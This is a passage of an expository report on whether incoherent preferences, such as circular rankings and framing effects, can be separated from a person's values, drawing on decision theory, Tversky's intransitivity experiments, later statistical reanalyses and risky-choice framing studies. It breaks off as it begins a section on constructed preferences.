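# Whether incoherent preferences can be separated from having values

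## Values, preferences and what it means for them to be incoherent

A person's preferences are incoherent when no consistent ranking of the options fits all of them. They may run in a circle, as when someone prefers a second flat to a first, a third to the second, and the first to the third. They may also change with wording, so that a patient might agree to an operation after hearing the survival rate but refuse it after hearing the equivalent death rate. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century over what such patterns mean. They may be mistakes, like errors in adding up a bill, which a person could correct without changing what she cares about. Or they may come with caring about several things at once, in which case removing them also changes what she values.

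The answer matters to anyone who consults another person's preferences to act on her behalf. Welfare economists do this when they judge a policy by what people want. AI developers do it too. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the dominant practice in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values) is to treat preferences as an adequate representation of those values.

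### Choosing, preferring and valuing

*The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) describes a renter who is looking at three flats and cares about space, a short commute and being near nature.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flat | Small | Medium | Close |
| Mid-sized flat | Medium | Short | Far |
| Large flat | Large | Long | Medium distance |

A woman is comparing three flats on size, commute and closeness to nature. She prefers the mid-sized flat to the small one because it is roomier and closer to work. She prefers the large flat to the mid-sized one because it is roomier and closer to nature. And she prefers the small flat to the large one because it is closer to both work and nature. In each comparison she prefers the flat that is better on two of the three criteria, and her preferences form a circle.

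When the renter signs a lease, she makes a choice, which is an action. A preference is a comparative attitude that ranks one option above, below or level with another. A renter who misread the train timetable may choose a long commute without preferring one, and people have preferences about matters they cannot choose, such as which lottery prize to win. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson suggested defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists have largely not gone that far. Hausman (2012) separates four things people mean by "preference" in everyday speech: favouring something, expecting to enjoy it more, ranking it for choice, and judging it better by comparison. The last can be partial ("better for walks") or total ("better, everything considered"), and the renter's circular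 preferences are total.

Valuing is wider than preferring and covers the desires, commitments, emotions and judgements of what matters from which preferences arise. Samuel Scheffler proposed four conditions for valuing something for its own sake, which Kubala (2017) sets out and disputes in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*: the person believes the thing is good, is prone to feel certain emotions about it, experiences those emotions as appropriate, and tends to treat facts about it as reasons for acting. A renter who values nature thinks it is good to live near, feels sad when a developer builds over a meadow, thinks her sadness is appropriate, and treats a nearby meadow as a reason to choose a flat. She can meet all four conditions without any view on how many minutes of commuting the meadow is worth. Kubala thinks valuing requires even less. He holds that a man who starts following football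 during a tournament, plans his evenings around matches and feels real disappointment at a defeat values football, even if he denies that it is worth anything.

Valuing something does put some limits on preference. If the renter would not accept one extra minute on the train for any amount of woodland, it would be odd to say that she values woodland. But she could value it and still make any of a wide range of trade-offs, so she needs something more than her values to rank the flats. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' three-stage model, a person evaluates the options by each value separately, makes those evaluations comparable where she can, and then decides. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought the middle stage creates something new. He wrote that "Reasons do not come with previously assigned weights" and that deciding is partly a matter of assigning them.

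The renter's circle arises in that middle stage. By size alone she ranks the flats large, mid-sized, small. By commute she ranks them mid-sized, small, large, and by nature small, large, mid-sized. Each ranking is consistent, but combining them by counting advantages produces a circle, just as majority voting among three consistent voters can. A more sophisticated rule would not necessarily avoid the circle, because Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause proved in 1986 that no rule for combining such partial rankings meets four plausible-looking conditions and also produces a complete, transitive ranking.

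### What coherence requires

Coherent preferences satisfy several formal conditions, or axioms. The table gives four of them, each with a violation.

| Condition | What it requires | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. | She cannot rank two flats, and one more square metre in either does not settle it. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C. | She prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. |
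| Independence | If A is at least as preferred as B, this still holds after mixing each with the same chance of some third outcome. | She takes a sure sum over a gamble, then switches once both options lose the same chance of that sum. |
| Description invariance | Preferences do not depend on how someone describes the same outcome. | She accepts a price presented as a discount for cash and refuses it presented as a surcharge for cards. |

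The sugar example comes from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The drinker cannot taste a difference of one lump, so in that case she prefers less sugar for her health. But she can taste a difference of two lumps, and then she prefers more sugar because she has a sweet tooth.

A failure of completeness differs from indifference in how a small improvement to one option affects the preference. If the renter were exactly indifferent between the small flat and the mid-sized one, she would prefer a slightly bigger version of the mid-sized flat, since she likes space. If she has a preferential gap instead, she stays undecided after the small improvement. Thoma imagines a building with flats of every size and asks at exactly which size they become preferable to the small flat elsewhere. She argues that, for many renters, nothing in their attitudes determines that size.

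The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example of people violating independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a version with a hundred lottery tickets. In the first choice, the safe option pays $2,400 on every ticket, and the gamble pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. In the second choice, those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, so the safer option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the gamble pays $2,500 on 33. Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the gamble in the second, and see nothing wrong with doing so. This violates independence because the two choices differ only in what the 66 tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options.

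These conditions matter so much to economists because of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It adds one more technical condition, continuity: if a person ranks three options from best to worst, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one. Now take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. The theorem proves that a person's preferences among the lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if one can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

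EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Suppose a different renter, whose preferences aren't circular, ranks the large flat first and the small one last, and considers the mid-sized flat exactly as good as a 75% chance of the large one and a 25% chance of the small one. If we score the small flat 0 and the large one 1, the mid-sized flat scores 0.75. If we score them 1 and 5 instead, it scores 4. We can choose the zero point and the unit freely, but her preferences determine everything else.

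No such numbers fit the Allais choices. Taking the safe option in the first choice means that 0.34u($2,400) is greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), once the shared 66 tickets are removed from both sides. Taking the gamble in the second choice means that it is smaller.

People sometimes read too much into the theorem. It does not show that anyone calculates utilities, or that reason requires us to follow the axioms. The utilities also do not measure pure strength of desire. As Thoma points out, someone who wants every extra euro equally can satisfy all the axioms and still dislike risk, and her utilities will reflect that dislike. If someone violates the axioms, the theorem does not provide any particular set of utilities for her.

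Von Neumann and Morgenstern state their axioms for lotteries themselves, not for descriptions of lotteries, so description invariance is not among the axioms. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman made this assumption explicit by listing it among the substantive principles behind expected utility theory, alongside transitivity, dominance and cancellation (the idea behind independence).

### When incoherence is separable

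In this report, a person's incoherence is separable when her own attitudes determine exactly one coherent preference ordering that could replace her incoherent one. These attitudes include her desires and commitments, her views on how much each of them matters, and her views on which circumstances should make no difference.

Incoherence sometimes passes this test easily. Suppose the renter has decided, on reflection, how many minutes of travel she would accept for ten more square metres, and has equally firm views about nature, but compares flats in a hurry by counting advantages. Her circular preferences come from that shortcut. The trade-offs she has already settled on determine the ranking that should replace them, and she would recognise that ranking as hers.

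Without the exchange rates, her attitudes might not determine which of her three pairwise preferences to give up. They would then not determine which ranking to adopt, because three of the six possible rankings without ties each keep two of her preferences and reverse the third. For example, ranking the flats large, mid-sized, small reverses only her preference for the small flat over the large. The Allais case is similar. A person can become consistent by taking either the safe option both times or the gamble both times, and Thoma conjectures that there is often no psychological fact about which of the two better reflects their attitude to risk.

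Some coherent ordering can always replace a person's preferences, however confused they are, because complete indifference among all options satisfies every axiom. The existence of a coherent ordering therefore doesn't show that her values survive being made coherent. A stricter standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, requires that a person with gaps in her preferences be able to fill them without breaking the other axioms. That may be a sensible demand on a rational person, but it is still too weak to test whether her values survive. There may be dozens of ways to fill the gaps, and an adviser who picks one has supplied something the person did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts incomplete preferences by whether they can be resolved in exactly one way, in several, or not at all. Only those with exactly one resolution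 pass the test here.

The test concerns the attitudes a person has now. If she settles her trade-offs next week, she will be creating a ranking rather than discovering one she already had. The result can also depend on the options. For example, the same renter may pass for flats that differ only in size and fail for flats that differ in three respects.

### How incoherence could be part of valuing

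Philosophers call one thing constitutive of another when it is part of what the other is. The claim that incoherence is constitutive of valuing could mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

It could be a claim about mechanism, namely that whatever produces a person's values also produces her inconsistencies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour explanations of this kind, in which many biases come from sensible use of limited computing power. Acting from habit, for instance, takes less computation than planning. This is the easiest of the three claims to support by experiment, but it doesn't settle whether the inconsistencies can be separated from the values, because it may still be possible to tell them apart even if the same mechanism produces both.

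A stronger claim, about content, is that an accurate statement of what a person values has to include the incoherence. Thoma describes a renter who wants tasteful fixtures and draws no finer distinctions. She is shown a row of flats running from clearly tacky to clearly tasteful, in which neighbours differ by something as small as one ornate golden door handle. No single handle makes a tacky flat tasteful, so she is indifferent between neighbours, yet she strictly prefers the last flat to the first. Any transitive ranking has to draw a line between two neighbours, even though her desire doesn't distinguish them. Thoma says the renter may have to pick that line arbitrarily, and grants for the sake of argument that rationality requires her to pick. A bolder reading is that every transitive ranking misrepresents her desire.

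Larry Temkin argues against transitivity. Speed may matter most between cars A and B, safety between B and C, and beauty between A and C, and he sees no reason why the three comparisons should then be transitive. John Broome replies that if the comparison really changes what a car offers, the car's description should include that change, and if it does not, the ranking should stay the same. This is a good reply, but it needs a limit on how finely outcomes may be divided. Without one, as Gustafsson observes, every apparent violation disappears and the axioms rule out nothing.

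The remaining claim is that, as a matter of what valuing means, nobody values certain things unless her preferences are incoherent in some respect. The clearest example is Joseph Raz's account of friendship, which *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang 2001) reconstructs and rejects. On this account, a friend who is offered money to end the friendship refuses indignantly. Raz argues that she cannot believe friendship is worth less than the money, or the same. If she believed it was worth more, she should be glad to buy friendships at a good price, and she is not. Raz concludes that she must believe the two cannot be compared, and that a person without this belief is incapable of friendship.

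Chang answers that a true friend surely thinks a friendship worth more than a dollar. She also imagines someone who hears the question for the first time, and finds it hard to believe that this person's answer could show that all her past friendships were not friendships. This seems right about the belief, but it is a weaker objection to the idea that the refusal itself is part of friendship, which Chang accepts for the sake of argument. Even if Raz were right, he would have shown only that valuing friendship requires a gap in one's preferences, not that it requires them to be circular or sensitive to wording.

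Donald Davidson held almost the opposite view, that coherence is part of what makes an attitude a preference. He compared preferring with measuring length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what a number for length meant, so we have to interpret "longer than" as transitive, and "prefers" likewise. On this view, at least one of the three apparent preferences in the renter's circle is something else, such as a passing inclination or a mistake by whoever described her. Davidson's claim covers only preference, so someone could accept it and still say that the renter values space, quiet mornings and woodland, since none of Scheffler's conditions mentions an ordering.

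### Three answers

Those who regard incoherence as a removable error can point to the harm it does. A person whose preferences run in a circle is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that her preferences allow at each step but that leaves her worse off by those same preferences. Welfare economists who practise preference purification treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have without them. The view that incoherence is a removable error needs two premises, that she ought to be coherent and that her attitudes determine which coherent preferences she should have. Arguments about harm are relevant mainly to the first. The view would gain support if people who noticed their own inconsistency tended to revise it, and did so in the same direction however the question was worded.

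If incoherence is part of valuing, we would expect some people to understand that their preferences are inconsistent and stand by them, because each judgement still seems right to them. Thoma sets such cases aside as the hard ones. When a person's desires are not vague and only an inconsistent ranking represents them accurately, an economist has to either call the desires irrational or stop requiring consistency.

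Thoma's own answer is that there is often no fact about what the coherent values would be. She agrees with the first camp that people ought to be coherent, but denies that this gives anyone else a ranking to work from. A renter in this position might readily revise her preferences, but she might favour the large flat after a walk in the woods and the mid-sized one after a delayed train, and neither revision would be more faithful to her than the other.

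## Whether people's preferences really run in circles

The renter whose preferences form a circle is an invented example. Real cases are hard for psychologists to identify, because people often choose differently when offered the same two things several times. Suppose someone picks A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C over A on Wednesday. Her preferences may be circular, or she may have made a mistake on one of those days, or her circumstances may have changed by Wednesday. If she made a mistake, correcting it restores a ranking she already had and leaves her values unchanged. If her circumstances changed, there may be nothing to correct. Truly circular preferences are harder to fix, because she would have to give up at least one of the three to make them coherent.

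### Tversky's gambles

The best-known attempt to find circular preferences is an experiment in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky used five gambles, each of which paid a prize if a spinner stopped on black and nothing otherwise.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings per play |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
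| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so participants could compare prizes exactly but had to judge chances by eye. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize. He expected the same people to choose e over a, because the difference in chance between those two is easy to see. Someone who chooses this way prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

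Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, and Tversky invited back the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. Tversky took a student to prefer whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. By this measure, six of the eight had circular preferences, five of them by a margin that he calculated to be statistically significant. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time.

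Tversky's explanation was a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. A person who follows it compares options on one dimension first, and turns to a second only if the difference on the first is too small to matter. In his example, an employer wants the most intelligent applicant but knows that IQ scores are unreliable, so she treats gaps of less than three points as ties and then hires the more experienced person. Each of her decisions is sensible, but several gaps of less than three points can add up to one that is large enough for her to act on.

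In an interview afterwards, one student described almost exactly this rule. When Tversky asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." Once Tversky had explained transitivity, the students were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it. This suggests that they would have seen a circle in their preferences as a mistake, which gives some support to the view that incoherence is an error that can be removed. But it does not show which preference each student would have reversed, and whether incoherence can be separated from having values depends on that.

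The circles also depended on the spacing of the gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles. Only six did when Tversky made the steps in probability larger, and eight when he made the steps in prize smaller.

### Choosing in circles without preferring in circles

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that Tversky's majority measure can find a circle where there is none. Its example is a doctoral adviser who meets her student three times a week, always at whichever meeting place is closer. On Mondays she teaches near the alumni centre (A), on Wednesdays near the business library (B) and on Fridays near the coffee shop (C). Her rankings, from closest to furthest, are ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday.

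She ranks A above B on Monday and Friday, B above C on Monday and Wednesday, and C above A on Wednesday and Friday. Over a term, she therefore chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Her preferences are circular by Tversky's measure, even though they are transitive on each day.

Regenwetter and colleagues use a stricter test. Take any transitive ranking of the three places. Score one point if it puts A over B and one point if it puts B over C, and subtract a point if it puts A over C. The total can never exceed one, because a ranking that earns both points must also lose one. A person who moves between transitive rankings has choice frequencies that are averages over those rankings, so the same limit applies to them:

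P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This is called the triangle inequality. The adviser just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time, fails, since 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1. No mixture of transitive rankings can produce those choices. Someone whose choices look orderly can also fail. Suppose a second adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. Her majority choices don't form a circle, but she fails because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

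We can easily remove the first adviser's apparent incoherence without changing her values. She wants a short walk, so "the library when I am teaching next door" is a different option from "the library when I am across campus". But suppose the same three rankings came and went for no reason she could give. Her preferences would still be transitive at every moment, but a friend choosing on her behalf would have three equally common rankings and no reason to act on one rather than another. Her choices could therefore satisfy the triangle inequality even though she had no single ranking.

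### What the stricter test found

Tversky's evidence looks much weaker under later analysis. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that he had used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one of his majority circles was significant under the right one. Regenwetter and colleagues then applied the triangle inequality to his eight students. Six fell outside the limits, but only one by more than chance could easily explain. This student chose a over d 60% of the time, d over e every time, and a over e only 25% of the time, so the total is 0.60 + 1.00 − 0.25 = 1.35, above the limit of 1. With 20 choices per pair, the first student's circle could be due to chance. Moreover, Tversky had selected these eight because they seemed prone to circles.

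He also made the students choose every time, without letting them say they were indifferent or undecided. Someone with a preferential gap between two gambles might pick each about half the time, and Regenwetter and colleagues point out that frequencies close to a half often produce majority circles by accident. An apparent circle may therefore reflect preferential gaps rather than circular preferences.

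To get cleaner evidence, they repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They raised the prizes to 2007 values and added two new sets of gambles, one with equal average winnings and one with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. One student significantly failed the test on both sets of cash gambles, and nobody failed it on the other set. Two failures in 54 tests is slightly fewer than chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The test was reasonably sensitive, since in simulations it rejected about 77% of randomly drawn patterns that break the inequality.

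Other researchers reached similar conclusions by estimating how often people choose by mistake. In *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009) estimated a separate error rate for each choice from how often people reversed themselves when shown it again. They found that few people repeated a circular pattern. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit any kind of lexicographic semiorder.

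However, choice frequencies cannot fully settle the matter. The table shows four imaginary people, the last from *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024).

| Person | A over B | B over C | A over C | Total | Are her preferences transitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each | 67% | 67% | 33% | 1.00 | Yes, at every moment |
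| Always prefers in a circle, but slips in a third of her choices | 67% | 67% | 33% | 1.00 | No |
| Always prefers in a circle, but slips in 30% of her choices | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.10 | No |
| Always ranks ABC, but slips in 5%, 5% and 25% of her choices | 95% | 95% | 75% | 1.15 | Yes |

The first two people choose with identical frequencies, although one is always transitive and the other never is. The last person has a single stable ranking but fails the test because she slips more often on one of the comparisons. Her incoherence is the easiest kind to separate from a person's values, since removing the slips leaves exactly one ranking. The rarity of circles does not establish that people have a stable transitive ranking either, because Rubinstein and Segal (2012) proved that some random ways of choosing also produce few circles.

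### Hunger and other changes of state

Some of the stronger evidence in Regenwetter and colleagues' collection came from animals. In a 2001 experiment, four of twelve jays showed statistically significant violations of the triangle inequality. But animals pose a problem that human participants mostly don't, because an experimenter can't explain the options to them. A bird has to learn about the options by trying them, and in most such experiments it eats as it learns.

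Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, used starlings to test whether this matters. They studied a related inconsistency, in which a poor third option changes the preference between two better ones. The birds chose between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter one. During training they also met one of two inferior "decoy" options. One decoy supplied more food overall than the other, so the birds trained with it were better fed.

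The researchers first left out the decoys and gave the birds extra food in the amounts that each decoy would have supplied. Birds that got less food favoured the larger, later reward more strongly, so hunger alone was enough to shift the preference. When the researchers added the decoys and let food intake vary, the preference shifted in the same direction, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). When they used the decoys but equalised intake with extra food, they detected no shift.

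Each decoy group had only six birds, so the last result is weak evidence on its own. It is more convincing alongside the first result and the finding that, when intake varied, the gap between the two treatments widened over a session as the difference in food eaten built up. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger may also explain an earlier result with grey jays, in which one group had gathered about 62 raisins before the test and the other about 25. They do not claim that it explains every inconsistency in animals. Their experiments did not test three-way circles, so they do not show why four of the twelve jays failed the triangle inequality.

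The same reasoning applies to circular preferences, as their example of a diner shows. She prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Nobody would call her incoherent, because what she would get from each item changes between choices.

A change of state can also distort a choice. Someone who buys too much food for next week because she is hungry today would probably say that today's hunger should have made no difference. We can discount the hunger in her case, but for the diner we need to include it in the description of the options. In both cases we rely on the person's own view of which circumstances matter, and the person's values stay the same.

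### Circles that noise does not explain

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, suspected that earlier researchers had found few circles because they had little theory to guide their choice of gambles. They based their own gambles on a paradox that Steinhaus and Trybula described in 1959. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. Portfolio B pays $3 million for certain. Portfolio C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A pays more than B two times in three, B pays more than C two times in three, and C pays more than A five times in nine.

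A broker who earns a bonus for picking the better performer of each pair should therefore choose in a circle. Her circle can be separated from her values, because she wants only the best chance of a bonus, and her preferences among those chances are transitive. Choosing A over B gives her a different chance of a bonus from choosing A over C.

The 100 students in the experiment had no such incentive. They chose knowing that one of their choices, drawn at random, would be played for real money. In one set of three options, X paid £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise, Y paid £10 for certain, and Z paid £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise. The students took Y over X in 71.5% of choices, Z over Y in 64.5%, and X over Z in 73%. A student's three choices formed a circle about 59% of the time. The average across the ten specially designed sets was 26.5%, compared with 6% in a control set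 of a more familiar kind.

Some of the results suggest that the circles were not just noise. Every student answered each question twice. In the designed sets, students gave the same three answers both times in 366 cases, and 117 of these were circles. If circles came from slips, they should be rare among repeated answers. Students who changed their answers less often also produced more circles, averaging 6.2 out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the rest.

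Switching between transitive rankings does not explain the results well either. Someone who drew one of the adviser's three rankings at random for each choice would produce a circle a third of the time, far below 59%. When the students saw all three gambles together, they put the certain £10 first 48.5% of the time, although they had chosen it only 35.5% of the time when Z was the only alternative. Any transitive ranking that puts the £10 first also puts it above Z, so a mixture of such rankings cannot produce both figures unless the mixture changes with the number of options on offer.

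But when Butler and Pogrebna changed two of the prizes in Z and one in X, the number of circles fell from 119 out of 200 to 42. Birnbaum has since argued that preferences that change, combined with slips, could explain their data.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to resolve this dispute by also using response times. People choose more slowly, and make more errors, when they value the options almost equally, so a slow choice is more likely to be a mistake. The researchers infer that a person prefers x to y if, for every time limit, the person chose x within that limit at least as often as y. They prove that if stronger preferences produce faster choices and the random noise averages out to zero, a person whose choices meet this condition cannot actually prefer y to x.

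They applied the method to two existing datasets, one from 60 people who made 960 choices each and another from 30 people who made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. One participant in the scanner preferred a 41% chance of $400 to a 38% chance of $425, and the $425 gamble to a 35% chance of $450. But this participant also preferred the $450 gamble to the $400 one, and the response times confirmed all three preferences. Another participant's choices seemed to form a similar circle, but the researchers did not count it because the response times left one of the three preferences in doubt.

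The method often could not identify every preference in a possible circle. Where it could, the median participant's preferences were circular in about 20% of cases in the larger group and about 9% in the smaller group. Typically, people accepted a series of small trade-offs between prize and probability but rejected the large trade-off those steps add up to, much as Tversky had predicted.

This is good evidence that some circles are systematic. It is weaker evidence that they express what people value, because a mental shortcut can be systematic too. In *Noise and Bias*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025) studied two such shortcuts: sticking to initial beliefs when new evidence arrives, and taking a sure sum whenever one is available. They found both noise and bias. Participants made more errors when the options were close in value. They also made more errors when the shortcut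 favoured the worse option, and those errors were faster than their correct choices.

The response-time method treats slow choices as the likely errors. If people's choices ran in a circle because they used a fast shortcut, the method could misclassify the shortcut as a preference. Neither experiment in *Noise and Bias* tested circular choices, so this remains only a possibility.

Other recent work suggests that some noise and bias could be reduced. In *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, Belzil and Jagelka (2025) found that the amount of noise in people's choices depends on how demanding and how rewarding it is to make an effort, which would be surprising if noise expressed what they cared about. In *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, Oprea and Woodford (2026) review evidence that many biases arise because the brain sensibly corrects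 for its own imprecision. If that is right, judging the options more exactly would also reduce some systematic inconsistencies.

A circle that remains after all this needs another explanation. It might come from selective integration, a way of weighing evidence that discounts whichever option is behind at each moment, from counting advantages, as the renter did, or from a threshold that the person is willing to defend. Sulis and Khan (2023), in *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, give an example of such a threshold from one author's taste in ice cream. He scores each kind from 0 to 100 for flavour and for how much acid reflux it causes. Double-fudge chocolate gets 100 on both scales, double chocolate 75, plain chocolate 50 and pistachio 25. If two kinds differ by 50 points or less in reflux, he takes the tastier one. If they differ by more, he takes the one that causes less reflux.

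He therefore prefers double-fudge to double chocolate, double chocolate to plain, plain to pistachio, and pistachio to double-fudge. Unlike Tversky's students, he knows that his preferences are circular, and he calls them principled. One example can't show how common such people are, but it shows how stable circular preferences can seem to the person who has them. Offering him more options at once does not produce a ranking either. Given double-fudge, double chocolate and pistachio together, he takes the pistachio, although he would choose double chocolate over pistachio if those were the only two.

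## Framing effects and preferences formed when the question is asked

The ice-cream eater's preferences run in a circle through four different desserts. A framing effect involves only two options, and a person's preference between them reverses when the description changes, which violates description invariance. Because the options stay the same, this looks more like a plain mistake than the circle does, and often it is one. But some people who change their answer with the wording are learning something from it, and others may have had no answer before someone asked.

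### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine an outbreak expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read them described as deaths.

| Group | Certain option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 152 students | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody (28%) |
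| 155 students | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so both groups chose between the same two programmes. Each student saw only one version, so no student gave contradictory answers. But 72% took the certain option in one version and only 22% in the other, so if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they seen the other version.

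Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory, which describes how people evaluate risky options. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further life gained or lost makes less difference than the one before. Suppose that saving x lives has a value of √x and losing x lives has a value of −√x. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth only 8.2. In the other version, 400 certain deaths are worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth −16.3, so the gamble is better. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities. The preferred option depends on whether one starts counting from 600 deaths or from none, and the formula doesn't determine which starting point to use.

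Another of their problems is an easy case. They asked 150 students to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and at the same time between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When 86 other students saw the sums worked out, all of them chose the better pair.

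The disease problem has no such sum. Tversky and Kahneman compare people who discover that their preferences depend on wording to a hiker who sees two peaks change in relative height as she walks. She concludes that some of her impressions must be wrong, even if she can't tell which. Her impressions can be checked against the peaks' true heights, but Tversky and Kahneman point out that preferences have no such standard. They thought most people would want their preferences not to depend on wording, but that it was not obvious which of the two preferences people should give up in the disease problem.

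### Does the effect survive better wording?

The basic result replicates reliably. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating variation in replicability*, combined results from 36 research teams and found the effect again, though smaller than in 1981. *Online panels in social science research* reports the effect in every sample tested. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 73.7% chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 41.0% chose it when they were described as deaths.

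Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, counts hundreds of studies that found the effect. He also notes that Tversky and Kahneman did not let their students say they were indifferent, and that most later researchers have not either. Tversky's experiment with gambles has the same weakness. A student who had no view about which programme was better still had to pick one, and the wording may have been her only basis for choosing.

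Researchers disagree more about the cause. The certain option, "200 people will be saved", leaves out what happens to the other 400. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that many people read it as "at least 200". If so, they are choosing between different options in the two versions, and their preferences may be consistent. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson tested this in *Exactly* (2013) by adding the word "exactly" to the options, and the effect remained.

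When other researchers completed the descriptions by giving the numbers of both survivors and deaths in each version, the effect usually disappeared. DeKay and Dou found in a 2024 experiment that some of it remained, but only 97 people had seen the complete descriptions. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, aiming for 480 in the comparison of complete descriptions, and again found an effect. Incomplete descriptions therefore seem to explain only part of the original result.

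### What a choice of words can tell the listener

Listeners can also learn something from a speaker's choice of description. If a host calls a glass half empty, it was probably full earlier. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, argue that description invariance is a reasonable demand only under two assumptions, one of which is that the wording does not "leak" information that matters to the choice. They had argued in earlier work that some of the best-studied framing experiments violate this assumption.

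The patient who agrees to an operation only when she hears the survival rate might be inferring something from the surgeon's choice of statistic. Suppose surgeons mention survival 80% of the time when an operation is better than the alternatives and 40% of the time when it is worse, and otherwise mention deaths. If the patient starts out thinking that better and worse are equally likely, then after hearing "90% survive" she should put the probability that the operation is better at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds. After hearing "10% die", she should put it at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or one quarter. The two statements are logically equivalent, but they are different evidence because surgeons are more likely to mention survival when the operation is better.

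This patient's values are the same in both cases. She wants the operation if it is better than the alternatives, and the surgeon's words change how likely she thinks that is. If he told her how it compares, the difference would go away.

In an experiment the inference is mistaken, because the researcher picks the wording arbitrarily, but participants usually don't know that. Researchers could test how much of an effect comes from such inferences by telling participants that a coin toss decided the wording. In the disease problem it is unclear what participants could infer, since they are told that the estimates are exact. Perhaps students guess which programme the officials favour.

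### Bets, faces and moral opinions

In the cases so far, the person had settled values and either misread the question or drew a conclusion from it. But she may have had no preference until someone asked. Psychologists call a preference formed this way constructed, as opposed to retrieved from memory.

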